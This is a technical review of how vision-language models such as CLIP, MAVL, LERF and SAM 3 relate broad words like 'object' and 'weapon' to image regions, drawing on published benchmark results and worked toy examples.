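# How broad words such as "object" map onto images in vision-language models

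## What does it mean for a word to cover part of an image?

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together so that it can relate them. Given a photograph of a nursery, it can pick the caption that fits, answer a question about the toys, or mark the part of the picture that a word describes. These tasks require mapping words to image content, which is much harder for some words than for others. "Object" is harder to map than "teddy bear" because teddy bears look much alike, while objects include teddy bears, guns, mugs and suitcases, which have no common appearance.

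Linguists call "object" a hypernym of "teddy bear" and "teddy bear" a hyponym of "object". This report uses "broad word" and "narrow word" instead. A word's scope in a given model is the set of image regions that the model treats as falling under the word, where a region is the part of an image that shows one thing. This set may not match what the word should cover. For example, a model may associate "object" strongly with mugs but only very weakly with guns, or may apply it to a patch of sky.

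### Contrastive models

A contrastive model connects words with pictures by placing both in a single space and measuring how close they lie. It converts each image and each piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers), with the same length for both. This vector is the item's embedding. The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021).

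CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, both trained from scratch on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. For each batch of N pairs (N was 32,768), the model computes a similarity score between every image and every text, which gives N² scores. An update then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the N² − N mismatched pairs score lower. No one defines the words or outlines the things in the pictures. Whatever CLIP has learned about "object" comes from which pictures appeared with texts containing the word.

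The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). In an invented example with three-number embeddings, a photograph of a teddy bear has the vector (2, 1, 2) and the text "teddy bear" has (2, 2, 1). The products sum to 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and both vectors have length 3, so the score is 8/9, or about 0.89. In the same example, the text "gun" has the vector (−2, 2, 1), "object" has (3, −2, 6), and a photograph of a gun has (−2, 1, 2).

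| Text | Photo of a teddy bear | Photo of a gun |
|---|---|---|
| "teddy bear" | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| "gun" | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| "object" | 0.76 | 0.19 |

In this toy model, whether "object" covers the gun depends on a cut-off as well as the scores. The scores are graded, so someone has to choose a cut-off to turn them into a scope. A cut-off of 0.5 would leave the gun outside that scope.

Researchers usually avoid setting a cut-off by comparing candidate names and choosing the best match. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which is to insert each name into a template such as "a photo of a {class name}", embed the results, and give the image the label with the highest cosine. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, this labels 77.0% of images correctly with the original CLIP and 85.0% with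 SigLIP 2, a 2025 successor. The choice of words matters even for narrow categories. Without a template, SigLIP 2 scored 81.1% with ImageNet's original category names and 83.5% with a reworded list, on the same categories and images. A scope is therefore, strictly, a property of a particular string of text in a particular model.

Making labels compete for probability works for alternatives such as "teddy bear" and "gun", but works badly for "teddy bear" and "object", because both are true of the same picture. CLIP multiplies its cosines by a learned scale before turning them into probabilities. Radford and colleagues started that scale at about 14 and capped it at 100. On the toy teddy bear photo, "teddy bear" is about six times as probable as "object" at a scale of 14, and more than 300,000 times as probable at 100. A near-zero probability for "object" is therefore not evidence that the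 model excludes the bear from what the word covers.

### Patches and what they carry

CLIP's score compares a text with a whole image, while scope concerns regions of the image. Relating the score to regions depends on how the image encoder divides the image. Most current encoders follow the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts an image of H × W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches has 196 of them. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, adds a code for its position, and passes the sequence through layers of self-attention, which update each patch's vector with a weighted mix of information from all the others. The encoder also processes an extra vector along with the patches, and the final state of that vector represents the whole image.

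After a few such layers, a patch's vector describes more than its own square. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal vectors as input, to decide from two patch vectors whether the patches belong to the same object. Always answering "different" would be right 72.6% of the time on their scene photographs. The probe reached 82.9% on CLIP's vectors and 90.2% on those of DINOv2-Large, an encoder that learned from images without captions. CLIP's patch vectors therefore carry information about which patches belong together, though the probe closes only a little over a third of the gap between the 72.6% baseline and a perfect score.

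The signal is also local. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the chance of the probe joining two patches of one object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, down to a floor above zero. The probe joins patches of large objects less reliably than patches of small ones, and the signal groups parts with their wholes. When single patches are scored against the word "object", the score for a patch on a mug's handle should therefore depend on the mug, and the score for a patch of table beside it may depend on the mug slightly too.

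Some older systems divide an image into regions instead of patches. As Vo explains in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a region-based encoder first runs a detector that proposes candidate regions, then computes one vector for each. This is convenient for studying narrow words, but it makes the study of "object" circular, because the detector determines what counts as a thing before any word is involved.

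### Models that answer in text

The assistants most people use are instead text-answering models, which take an image and a question and write a reply. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) built one from three parts: an image encoder of about 400 million parameters, a projector of 50 million, and a language model of 743 billion that had never processed images. The encoder produces patch vectors, and the projector converts each one into a vector of the size the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted patches and the question as one sequence, as if the patches were words.

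Models often merge neighboring patches before passing them to the language model. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) describes a system that merges each 2 × 2 block of patches into one vector, so a 448 × 448 pixel image reaches the language model as 196 vectors, each covering a square 32 pixels wide. A small item then shares a vector with its surroundings.

The two families of models share parts. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the early open assistant LLaVA joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model through a single projection matrix. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP and its relative SigLIP among the most popular encoders for text-answering models. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen 2.5-VL's encoder first trains on a CLIP-style objective, and then all the parts train together on questions about images. A lopsided scope learned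 in the contrastive stage can therefore carry over into a text-answering model, although joint training may change it.

A model that answers in text has no ready-made similarity score between the word "object" and an image region. Lee and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the average image vector and the average text vector was only 0.02 at the language model's input and rose to 0.91 by layer 77. The cosine test used with contrastive models does not carry over directly, so researchers have to infer what the word covers from the model's answers or its internal vectors.

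### Broad words, narrow words and the basic level

A gun is a kind of weapon, and a weapon is a kind of object. A taxonomy is a tree of categories in which each child is a kind of its parent. Computer vision mostly borrows its taxonomy from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into "synsets" and links each synset to broader and narrower ones. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, and Radford and colleagues added WordNet's synsets to the search queries they used to collect CLIP's training data.

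People do not use all levels of such a tree equally. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) reported twelve experiments showing that one level, which it called the basic level, has a special standing. "Chair" is basic, "furniture" is superordinate (above it), and "kitchen chair" is subordinate (below it).

Their explanation rests on cue validity, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Having feathers, for example, is a highly valid cue for "bird". The sum of the validities of all a category's attributes measures how well the category stands out. "Furniture" scores low because its members have few attributes in common. "Kitchen chair" also scores low because living-room chairs have nearly all the same attributes, so each is a weak cue. "Chair" scores high because chairs have many attributes in common that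 tables and lamps lack.

To test this, Rosch and colleagues had 200 students list attributes for 90 names, with twenty students per name, and kept the attributes that at least six of the twenty listed. "Furniture" had three such attributes, its basic-level members averaged nine, and their subordinates averaged about ten. After seven judges checked the lists, "furniture" had none and its basic-level members averaged seven. Shape showed a similar pattern. The researchers averaged pairs of outline drawings and asked people to identify the results. Averages of two items from the same basic category were named correctly 78% of the time. When the items came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a table, people identified the superordinate no better than chance unless one of the original items was still visible. When students named pictures freely, 1,595 of 1,618 answers were basic-level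 names and one was a superordinate, even though students from the same population made no errors when asked to verify the superordinate names.

Which level is basic depends on a person's knowledge. The students treated "bird", "fish" and "tree" as basic, although the researchers had expected "sparrow", "trout" and "oak" to be. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found that experts use subordinate names as often as basic ones in their own field, and categorise equally fast at both levels. Whether vision-language models favour the human basic level is a separate empirical question.

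Counting steps in WordNet doesn't identify the basic level either. For *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015), Wang and Cottrell asked crowd workers to sort the 1,860 synsets behind ImageNet's 2012 challenge into the three levels, and settled some of the disagreements by hand. This produced 308 basic categories at different heights in the tree, such as "wolf" at 2, "dog" at 5 and "fish" at 9. Two words at the same height may therefore differ greatly in how broad they seem to a speaker.

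### Three senses of granularity

Researchers use the term "granularity" for how coarse or fine a mapping from words to images is. The term covers three properties that can vary independently.

One factor is the word's level in the taxonomy. A model that responds to "weapon" only when it would also respond to "gun" fails to distinguish the broader category from the narrower one.

The region a word covers can also vary in size, from a wheel to a car to a row of parked cars. These sizes are not levels of a taxonomy, because a wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car. Rosch and colleagues excluded sets such as parts of the body from their taxonomies for this reason. A model could have the right taxonomic level for "object" and still mark a mug's handle when it should mark the whole mug.

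A word can also match some members of its category better than others. In the toy table, "object" scores 0.76 with the teddy bear and 0.19 with the gun, a gap that remains at whatever level one puts the word. Human categories are uneven too. Rosch and Mervis found that people see an item as more typical of its category the more attributes it shares with the other members. McCloskey and Glucksberg reported in *Natural categories* that participants disagreed about borderline cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, and often contradicted their own answers from an earlier session. A model therefore shouldn't be expected to score every member equally, but it does fail if a word excludes a clear member, for example if "object" excludes a gun.

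Taxonomic level and evenness are the main concerns here. Region size is mostly a complication, because a low score for a region may come from a badly drawn boundary and have little to do with the word.

### Why "object" is a hard case

"Furniture" had no common attributes left after the judges had gone through the lists. Anything true of every object is also true of every piece of furniture, so "object" can't have more common attributes than "furniture" does. Most of the attributes that students gave for superordinates like "tool" described use in very general terms. Weapons still share a use, since they are for harming, but objects have no use, shape or colour in common.

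Calling a solid item in a photograph an "object" is almost always correct. Rosch and colleagues noted that if category cue validity were a true probability, the most inclusive category would always score highest, so they did not treat it as one. Because "object" fits nearly every item, it carries almost no information, and a model has little to gain from learning it.

"Object" is also unusual in that it contrasts with what computer vision calls stuff: sky, grass, water and other material without a definite outline, as opposed to countable things. A word like "gun" contrasts with sister categories such as "knife", and a model can learn the difference from examples of each. Models do contain the information needed to separate objects from stuff. A linear probe that Lee and colleagues trained on their projector's output separated object from background with an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it would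 rank a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time. But the probe learned from labels that the researchers supplied, so its success doesn't show whether the model connects that distinction with the word "object".

Even a person who can see a scene clearly may not know how many objects are in it. It is clear what counts as one chair, but a capped pen might be one object or two, and a bookshelf might be one object or two hundred, depending on why someone is asking.

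Finally, captions seldom use "object" for anything that has a more specific name. In the laboratory, students naming pictures gave only one superordinate answer in 1,618, and people who write captions probably have similar habits. If so, "object" turns up mainly where the writer could not identify something or was using a set phrase. CLIP's training data did little to correct for this. Radford and colleagues took at most 20,000 pairs for each search query, so a word that covers thousands of kinds of thing had the same limit as a word that covers one. Trott's *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)* relays a related hypothesis about prepositions: because they appear in very few captions, a model can match images with captions well while ignoring the distinctions they express. Plausibly, matching also rarely depends on the difference between an object and a non-object, so a model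 could ignore that difference too.

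## What do models pick out when asked for an "object"?

A direct way to test whether a model has learned to tell objects from everything else is to give it the word "object" and look at the regions it returns. Computer vision already had a suitable test, class-agnostic detection, in which a system draws a box around every object in an image without naming any of them. *Class-agnostic Object Detection with Multi-modal Transformer* (Maaz, Rasheed et al., 2021) ran this test with plain English queries such as "all objects" and "all entities".

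### Detectors that take "all objects" as a query

Maaz and colleagues used three detectors trained on images and text: GPV-1, MDETR and their own MAVL. None of the three is a contrastive model like CLIP. MDETR and MAVL were trained on about 1.3 million image-text pairs with boxes around the things the text mentions. MAVL first turns the image into candidate regions, then combines these with the embedding of the query and outputs boxes with scores.

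Three standard detectors, trained on the same boxes without any text, served as a comparison. Each system was limited to its top 50 boxes per picture. A box counted as a match if its intersection over union with an annotated box (the area the two share, divided by the area they cover together) was at least 0.5. Recall is the share of annotated objects that had a match.

MAVL had higher recall than the best text-free detector on all five photo collections. The margin was 5.9 points on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes (65.0% against 59.1%), but only 1.3 points on LVIS, which labels many more categories (37.0% against 35.7%). Average precision, which falls when wrong boxes rank above right ones, improved much more, for example from 26.4 to 43.6 on COCO. Training with text therefore helped mostly with ranking objects above clutter, and less with finding objects that the other detectors missed.

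Those headline figures pool the boxes from several queries. Recall for each query on its own looks less impressive:

| Query to MAVL | Pascal VOC | COCO | KITTI (street scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "all objects" | 85.5% | 58.4% | 64.0% |
| "all entities" | 88.4% | 54.6% | 59.5% |
| "all visible entities & objects" | 89.0% | 61.6% | 63.0% |
| "all obscure entities & objects" | 86.6% | 59.1% | 63.5% |
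| "all small objects" | 83.9% | 58.9% | 65.2% |
| all five pooled | 91.0% | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| RetinaNet (no text) | 86.6% | 59.1% | 57.6% |

On Pascal VOC and COCO, the query "all objects" alone found slightly fewer objects than RetinaNet, a detector that takes no text input. A longer query, "all visible entities & objects", beat RetinaNet by about 2.5 points on both datasets, and pooling all the queries added another 2.0 points on Pascal VOC and 3.4 on COCO.

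"Objects" and "entities" are near-synonyms here, yet replacing "objects" with "entities" raised recall by 2.9 points on Pascal VOC and lowered it by 3.8 on COCO and 4.5 on KITTI. Average precision on Pascal VOC rose from 51.3 to 65.2. As with the reworded category names on ImageNet, what the model picks out depends on the exact wording. Adjectives also had some of their intended effect. "All little objects" improved recall for small items, and "all long objects" helped with elongated ones.

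The queries also found kinds of objects that the training text had never mentioned. MAVL had good recall for rare categories such as lynx, humidifier and armadillo, some of which never appeared in its training captions. In a stricter test, Maaz and colleagues deleted every caption that mentioned any of 60 COCO categories, retrained MAVL on the rest, and used MAVL's boxes to teach a second detector about unknown objects. In the first round, the second detector found 50.1% of the unknown objects, compared with 14.4% when it used its own region proposals. This matters for a word like "object" because nobody can write captions that name every kind of thing the word should cover.

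However, the word "object" probably does not explain this performance. Maaz and colleagues also trained and tested a version of MAVL without any text, while keeping the boxes grouped by caption. After ten epochs (passes through the training data), recall on COCO was 58.3% without text and 62.0% with the query "all objects". On Pascal VOC, it was 86.7% without text and 89.1% with the query.

The grouping of boxes by caption mattered more. The researchers broke up the groups by sampling boxes at random, about six at a time, and trained for longer to compensate. Average precision on Pascal VOC fell from 61.6 to 35.1, although recall fell only from 86.7% to 82.7%. Their explanation is that the groups teach the model about context, because things mentioned together tend to occur together. The model mostly didn't need the captions' words. In these detectors, "all objects" appears to work largely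 as a request for the default output, which is whatever the training boxes taught the model to treat as foreground.

### Sky, roads and unlabelled rocks

If the boxes determine the scope, it matters what people drew them around. Wan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ECAD*, argue that the standard datasets are "thing-centric" because they label discrete, countable items and leave the rest as background. Detectors trained on these datasets, including MAVL, learn the same notion of an object, and widening the vocabulary doesn't help because the new categories are also countable things.

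To measure the effect, Wan and colleagues had annotators add boxes to 5,000 LVIS images for what the original labels left out. The additions include "stuff", such as sky, roads, grassland, water and sports courts, and ordinary things, such as rocks, trees, windows, billboards and police lights. All 145,631 boxes, about 29 per image, have the same label, "object".

The researchers then compared earlier methods with their own detector, ECADet, which takes no text input. They measured average precision over a range of overlap thresholds, and recall with up to 100 boxes per image.

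| Method | All boxes | Small | Medium | Large | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | 20.8 | 4.4 | 18.4 | 41.6 | 39.3% |
| DiPEx (learned text prompts) | 26.6 | 16.3 | 29.5 | 35.6 | 39.7% |
| PF-RPN (no prompt) | 26.4 | 13.5 | 32.0 | 38.0 | 48.5% |
| ECADet, largest version | 41.0 | 25.5 | 44.7 | 55.0 | 61.9% |

The breakdown by size gives little support for the idea that MAVL misses the sky and the road. Sky, roads and courts usually fill large boxes, and MAVL scored higher on large boxes than any other earlier method in the comparison. It did worst on small boxes, with a score of 4.4. But large boxes also contain people, buses and sofas, so MAVL could miss every patch of sky and still score well on them. Wan and colleagues did not score things and stuff separately, which would be needed to settle the question.

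Training and design also contribute to the gap between MAVL and ECADet. The researchers trained ECADet on 1,000 images with the new, wider labels but ran MAVL as released. A simpler detector with the same image encoder, trained on the same 1,000 images, scored only 24.5, so 16.5 of ECADet's 41.0 points came from its design, not from a broader idea of what an object is.

DiPEx replaces the fixed phrase with prompt vectors trained to cover more of the concept. After training on the wider labels, it beat MAVL by 5.8 points in average precision, but its recall was almost the same. On drawings, paintings and bad-weather photographs, it scored 22.2 against MAVL's 36.1. These results give no sign that a better-tuned substitute for "object" would fix the coverage, but they are weak evidence about prompts alone because DiPEx and MAVL also differ in other ways.

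In ordinary English the sky isn't an object, so a model that leaves it out is using the word correctly. A box around the sky is still useful to Wan and colleagues, who want a robot or an assistant to be able to ground a phrase like "buildings under the sky". The rocks, windows and police lights, however, are objects by anyone's standard, and they were missing from the labels only because nobody had drawn the boxes.

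### "Object" as a yardstick

Detectors of this kind learn from boxes, but CLIP doesn't, so it might link "object" to regions quite differently. The best-known use of the word with CLIP is as a baseline for other words. *LERF* (Kerr, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of the same name that builds a three-dimensional model of a scene from ordinary photographs and attaches a CLIP embedding to each location, averaged over image crops that contain it. A user can then type "wooden spoon" and get a map of where it is in the kitchen.

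The difficulty is that a raw cosine doesn't say whether a match is good. A score of 0.28 between a location and "teddy bear" might be high or low. Kerr and colleagues therefore compare the query with four generic phrases, "object", "things", "stuff" and "texture". For a location with embedding φ, a query q and a generic phrase cᵢ, the relevancy score is

minᵢ exp(φ·q) / (exp(φ·cᵢ) + exp(φ·q)).

Each fraction is the query's probability in a comparison with one generic phrase, and the score is the lowest of these probabilities. A score under 0.5 means that at least one generic phrase fits the location better than the query does. Kerr and colleagues treat such locations as irrelevant when they make their videos.

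Suppose a location scores 0.28 with "teddy bear" and 0.22 with "object". Dividing the fraction through by its numerator gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.06)), or about 0.515. This is close to 0.5, the result for a tie, because CLIP's cosines differ by small amounts. In practice, Kerr and colleagues multiply the similarities by 10 first, which gives 1/(1 + exp(−0.6)), or about 0.646. If "texture" scored 0.25 at the same location, its comparison with "teddy bear" would give 0.574, which would become the final score. "Object" therefore affects the final score only where it matches the location better than the other three comparison phrases do.

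Published scores imply that queries beat the generic phrases by small margins. In the kitchen scene, the maximum relevancy was 0.83 for "blue dish soap" and 0.60 for "wooden spoon". With the factor of 10, these scores correspond to leads of about 0.16 and 0.04 in cosine similarity over the nearest generic phrase. Even so, the most relevant pixel fell inside the correct box for 80.3% of 72 labelled items across five scenes, compared with 54.8% for OWL-ViT, a detector that takes text queries.

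Because "object" is one of the baselines, a user who types "object" as the query causes one of the four comparisons to be between "object" and itself, which always gives exactly 0.5. The minimum can therefore never exceed 0.5, which makes the word unusable as a category, since no mug, gun or teddy bear in the scene can count as more relevant to "object" than the baseline. "Stuff" is also a baseline, so the score makes no use of the difference between things and stuff.

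A good baseline phrase should be roughly equally similar to everything. Kerr and colleagues chose the four phrases as "average" words for the queries users might make, and found them surprisingly robust, though they acknowledge that the choice is open to prompt engineering. If "object" were equally similar to every location, it would be a fair baseline, but it would be useless as a category because it couldn't separate a mug from the wall behind it.

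If "object" matches some things better than others, using it as a baseline distorts the scores of other queries. For example, a mug and a gun might each score 0.28 with their own names, while "object" scores 0.26 with the mug and 0.18 with the gun. If "object" is the closest generic phrase in both cases, the relevancy of "mug" is about 0.55 and that of "gun" about 0.73. The gun stands out more only because "object" matches it less well. LERF's accuracy suggests that such distortions are usually tolerable, but an average over 72 items could easily hide a few bad ones.

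### Phrases that SAM 3 turns down

More recent systems take a phrase and outline everything that matches it. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that accepts a "concept prompt", which can be a short noun phrase, one or more image exemplars (boxes around examples), or both. The noun phrase is a noun with optional modifiers, such as "yellow school bus", and the model is meant to return a mask for every matching instance in the image.

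"Object" qualifies as a simple noun phrase, and Carion and colleagues acknowledge that allowing any such phrase makes the task ambiguous. In their examples, "mouse" has two meanings, "cozy" is subjective, "brand identity" may not correspond to any region, and "mirror" may or may not include the frame. They had three experts annotate the test data, accepted more than one valid interpretation when scoring, and added a module to the model for handling ambiguity. Annotators of the training data could also reject phrases that were ambiguous or that no region could match.

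That last rule probably works against very broad words. Annotators also had to check that the masks covered every instance of a phrase, which is easy for "teddy bear" but close to impossible for "object" on a crowded desk, because people can count objects in different ways. A bookshelf, for example, can be one object or two hundred. Carion and colleagues don't say how often annotators rejected "object", but it seems unlikely that many images passed the check.

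SAM 3 also has a presence token, a part of the network that separately estimates the probability that the concept occurs anywhere in the image. The model multiplies this probability by each candidate region's match score to get the region's final score. If the presence probability is 0.1, a region with a match score of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.09. The usual cut-off for reporting a region is 0.5, so a low presence probability removes every region.

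Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, compared the regions SAM 3 reports with its second output, a map that scores every pixel for the phrase. They read this map before the presence score had been applied to it. For names of ordinary categories, the median acceptance rate (the share of images with at least one reported region) was 99%. For concepts that depend on context, such as "salient object" and "camouflaged object", it was 2%, even though every test image contained the concept. The pixel maps still often marked the correct region.

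| Prompt | Images | Accepted | Overlap of pixel map with correct region |
|---|---|---|---|
| "camouflaged object" | COD10K (mostly hidden animals) | 2% | 0.473 |
| "camouflaged animal" | COD10K | 6% | 0.767 |
| the animal's own name | COD10K | 67% | 0.797 |
| "see-through object" | Trans10K (glass items) | 1% | 0.840 |
| "glass" | Trans10K | 93% | 0.878 |

The presence score is the immediate cause of the missing regions. When Wu and colleagues fixed it at 1 and changed nothing else, the overlap between SAM 3's reported regions and the correct ones rose from 0.010 to 0.469 on COD10K, and from 0.002 to 0.398 for "salient object" on the test set DUTS-TE. They call this suppression of regions the presence veto.

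None of the prompts is "object" on its own, so the word's effect has to be inferred by comparing phrases. "Camouflaged animal" is accepted almost as rarely as "camouflaged object", so most of the refusals there seem to come from "camouflaged". The noun affects the map more. On these images, replacing "object" with "animal" raised the overlap from 0.473 to 0.767, while using the animal's exact name added only another 0.03. For glass items, the "object" phrase produced nearly as good a map as the plain noun, and almost all the loss was in the presence score.

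Wu and colleagues conclude that the veto is not a failure to encode the phrase, since the same text embedding produces the map. This argument is only partly convincing, because in a picture with one animal, a map that marks whatever looks like a foreground item would also overlap well with the answer. In their control, with the presence score fixed at 1, SAM 3 correctly returned nothing for only 22.4% of queries about absent concepts, down from 99.6%. Much of what the veto suppresses is therefore a response the model would also have given to a wrong phrase.

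Training can partly repair the link between phrase and region. Wu and colleagues trained copies of some of SAM 3's parts, amounting to about 2.9% of its size, on seven tasks of this kind. On COD10K, the resulting model, UNVEIL, scored 0.933 with "camouflaged object" and 0.931 with "camouflaged animal" (on a measure of structural similarity that runs to 1), so the choice of noun no longer mattered there. But UNVEIL also accepted "camouflaged object" on 79% of the DUTS-TE images, which people had labelled for objects that stand out. For most pictures, the phrase had come to cover more or less any prominent object, and the adjective had little effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks, which label each concept alone. UNVEIL's training data included images with no camouflaged object and scenes in which annotators had marked each region as salient or camouflaged, but UNVEIL still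 didn't keep the two apart on the DUTS-TE images when queried for one concept at a time.

MAVL is a useful comparison because it has no such veto in the tests that Maaz and colleagues ran, and always returns its top 50 boxes. On COD10K, the plain query "all objects" found 67.8% of the camouflaged items, and queries for "camouflaged" and "disguised" objects together found 69.1%. An "object" query can evidently find hidden animals when the system has to return boxes.

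### Where attention goes for a noun

Models that answer in text don't output boxes or masks by default, so researchers look instead at cross-attention, which is the weight that a word in the text gives to each part of the image. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2026) analysed cross-attention in pretrained models in *See What I Mean* and found that attribute words consistently produced sharp, localised patterns, while what they call object nouns produced diffuse, scattered ones.

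"Object nouns" here means nouns that name objects, such as "mug", not the word "object" itself. The result is still relevant to "object", because if attention from "mug" is already scattered, then scattered attention from "object" is not evidence that the model gives "object" a wide scope. A fair test would compare "object" with narrow nouns on the same pictures to see whether attention from "object" is more scattered.

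Sun and colleagues attribute the scatter partly to models spreading high-level information across many places. Colour belongs to particular patches, but the evidence that something is a mug may be spread over the handle, the rim and the table it stands on. They reduced the scatter by training the attention from nouns to match the outlines of the things named, which improved the models' performance on questions about specific items. This suggests that the scatter does some harm, though attention is at best an indirect guide to what a model applies a word to.

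### Which regions the word reaches

When asked for an "object", models most reliably pick out medium-sized and large countable items of the sort that people draw boxes around. They also pick out kinds of things that their training text never named, so the rarity of guns in captions is no general reason to expect models to miss them. Small items are the clearest misses. It remains unsettled whether sky and roads count as objects for these models, because the one benchmark that labels them groups them with rocks and windows.

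When the prompt "object" fails, the model often represents the right region but doesn't reliably link the word to it. MAVL found almost as many objects without text as with it, and SAM 3's maps covered hidden and transparent items that its final output left out. This is consistent with the suspicion that captions do little to teach a model what "object" means. Small changes in wording, such as "entities" or "see-through object", also had large effects.

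These results don't show whether the models find all kinds of objects equally well. Nearly all the scores are averages over whole datasets, so 65% recall on COCO could mean finding about two thirds of every category, or every mug and no knives. The detectors and SAM 3 also learned from boxes or masks, so their coverage is little evidence about a model like CLIP, which was trained with neither. The only evidence here about CLIP is LERF's successful use of "object" as a neutral baseline, which would be surprising if the word were strongly tied to objects and to nothing else.

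## Do models recognise broad categories as well as narrow ones?

Guns and knives are weapons, so a model that recognises both should also recognise weapons. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on contrastive models such as CLIP by scoring every picture against a broad label in two ways. If a model treats the label consistently, both ways should work about equally well.

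### Two ways to score "weapon"

Raw scoring compares the picture with the text "a photo of a weapon". Propagated scoring ignores the word "weapon" and gives the picture its highest score among the narrower labels beneath it, such as "gun" and "knife". Here is an invented example with four photographs:

| Photo | "weapon" (raw) | "gun" | "knife" | Propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
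| Knife | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Mug | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Teddy bear | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

Xu and colleagues measured success with average precision, which needs no cut-off. At each true weapon in the ranking, this measure takes the share of pictures so far that are weapons, then averages those shares. The raw scores rank the gun first, the mug second and the knife third, so the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and average precision is 0.83. The propagated scores rank both weapons at the top, so average precision rises to 1. The model in this example can already tell weapons from other things, but its score for the word "weapon" doesn't fully reflect that.

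To test this, the researchers took ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels and added the 820 broader labels above them in WordNet. A photograph of a leopard therefore also counts as "big cat", "feline", "mammal" and "animal". The table gives average precision in percent, averaged over labels. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and UniCL is a contrastive model that can also learn from category labels.

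| Model and training data | Narrow labels | Broad labels, raw | Broad labels, propagated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base size, 400 million pairs | 50.1 | 24.9 | 58.7 |
| OpenCLIP, base size, 400 million pairs | 47.1 | 20.1 | 54.5 |
| OpenCLIP, huge size, 2 billion pairs | 68.3 | 32.7 | 74.9 |
| UniCL, web captions only | 35.8 | 20.1 | 47.6 |
| UniCL, category labels only | 26.3 | 38.2 | 41.2 |
| UniCL, category labels and more web captions | 54.5 | 37.5 | 65.9 |

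CLIP scores about 34 points higher on broad labels when their scores are propagated up from the narrowest labels than when it uses their raw scores. Propagating from only one level down, as from the immediate children of "weapon" to "weapon" itself, raises CLIP from 24.9 to 45.4. Propagating from the narrowest labels improved results for 775 of the 820 broad labels.

Broad labels also start with an advantage, which makes CLIP's low raw score more striking. A random ranking scores roughly the share of pictures that have the label, and that share is larger for "animal" than for "leopard". Every picture counts as an "entity", the label at the top of the tree, so any ranking scores 100% for it. Nearly every ImageNet picture shows an object too, so this test is almost useless for the word "object". It is informative about words like "vehicle" and "instrument", which don't apply to many of the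 pictures.

Performance generally improved from abstract categories such as "signal" to specific ones such as "cougar", then dipped for the narrowest categories, which are probably rare in captions. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models are best at moderately fine-grained concepts.

The comparison may be unfair to the broad word, because propagated scoring uses a separate vector for every kind of weapon while raw scoring uses only one. If guns and knives lie in different parts of the embedding space, no single vector can be very close to both, and some gap would remain even in a model that had learned the category perfectly. Results from UniCL, which was trained only on category labels, partly address this objection. It scored 38.2 on broad labels with one vector each, higher than the largest OpenCLIP model. Its gap was only 3 points, though its poor performance on narrow labels keeps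 that gap small.

### Are the captions responsible?

Xu and colleagues blame the training text. UniCL's category labels came from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet that includes many broad categories, whereas people who write captions tend to use precise words. To check this, they searched OpenCLIP's training data for pictures similar to each ImageNet class and counted how often the class names appeared in the captions. Narrower names appeared more often, except for the very narrowest. The more the names of a broad label's narrower members outnumbered the label itself in the captions, the more propagated scoring helped the model, with a correlation of 0.43.

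This supports the suspicion that models rarely learn from captions what a very broad word covers. But a correlation of 0.43 leaves most of the variation between labels unexplained, and rare words could differ from common ones in other ways, such as being more abstract. The UniCL comparison is better evidence because the researchers varied the training data while keeping the same kind of model.

More data of the same sort doesn't close the gap, which grew from 34 points in the smallest OpenCLIP model to 42 in the largest. The raw score on broad labels rose from 20.1 to 32.7, but narrow labels improved more. Training UniCL on captions as well as category labels had a similar effect. Xu and colleagues describe this as a gain on narrow labels at the expense of broad ones, but with the full set of captions the raw score on broad labels fell by less than a point, while the score on narrow labels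 doubled.

### Vague descriptions get low scores

A broad word also gives less information than a narrow one, which separately affects the score. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues gave each model a COCO photograph with one or more correct texts and 100 wrong ones, and measured how highly it ranked the correct texts. The correct texts were ordinary captions, long, very detailed descriptions, or short prompts such as "a photo of a dog". Some wrong texts came from random pictures, and others were true captions with one noun swapped for something not in the picture.

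| Correct text | Against captions of random pictures | Against captions with one wrong noun |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary caption | 94.8 | 28.1 |
| Long, detailed description | 81.3 | 13.6 |
| Prompt naming several things | 74.4 | 7.2 |
| Prompt naming one thing | 55.7 | 4.5 |

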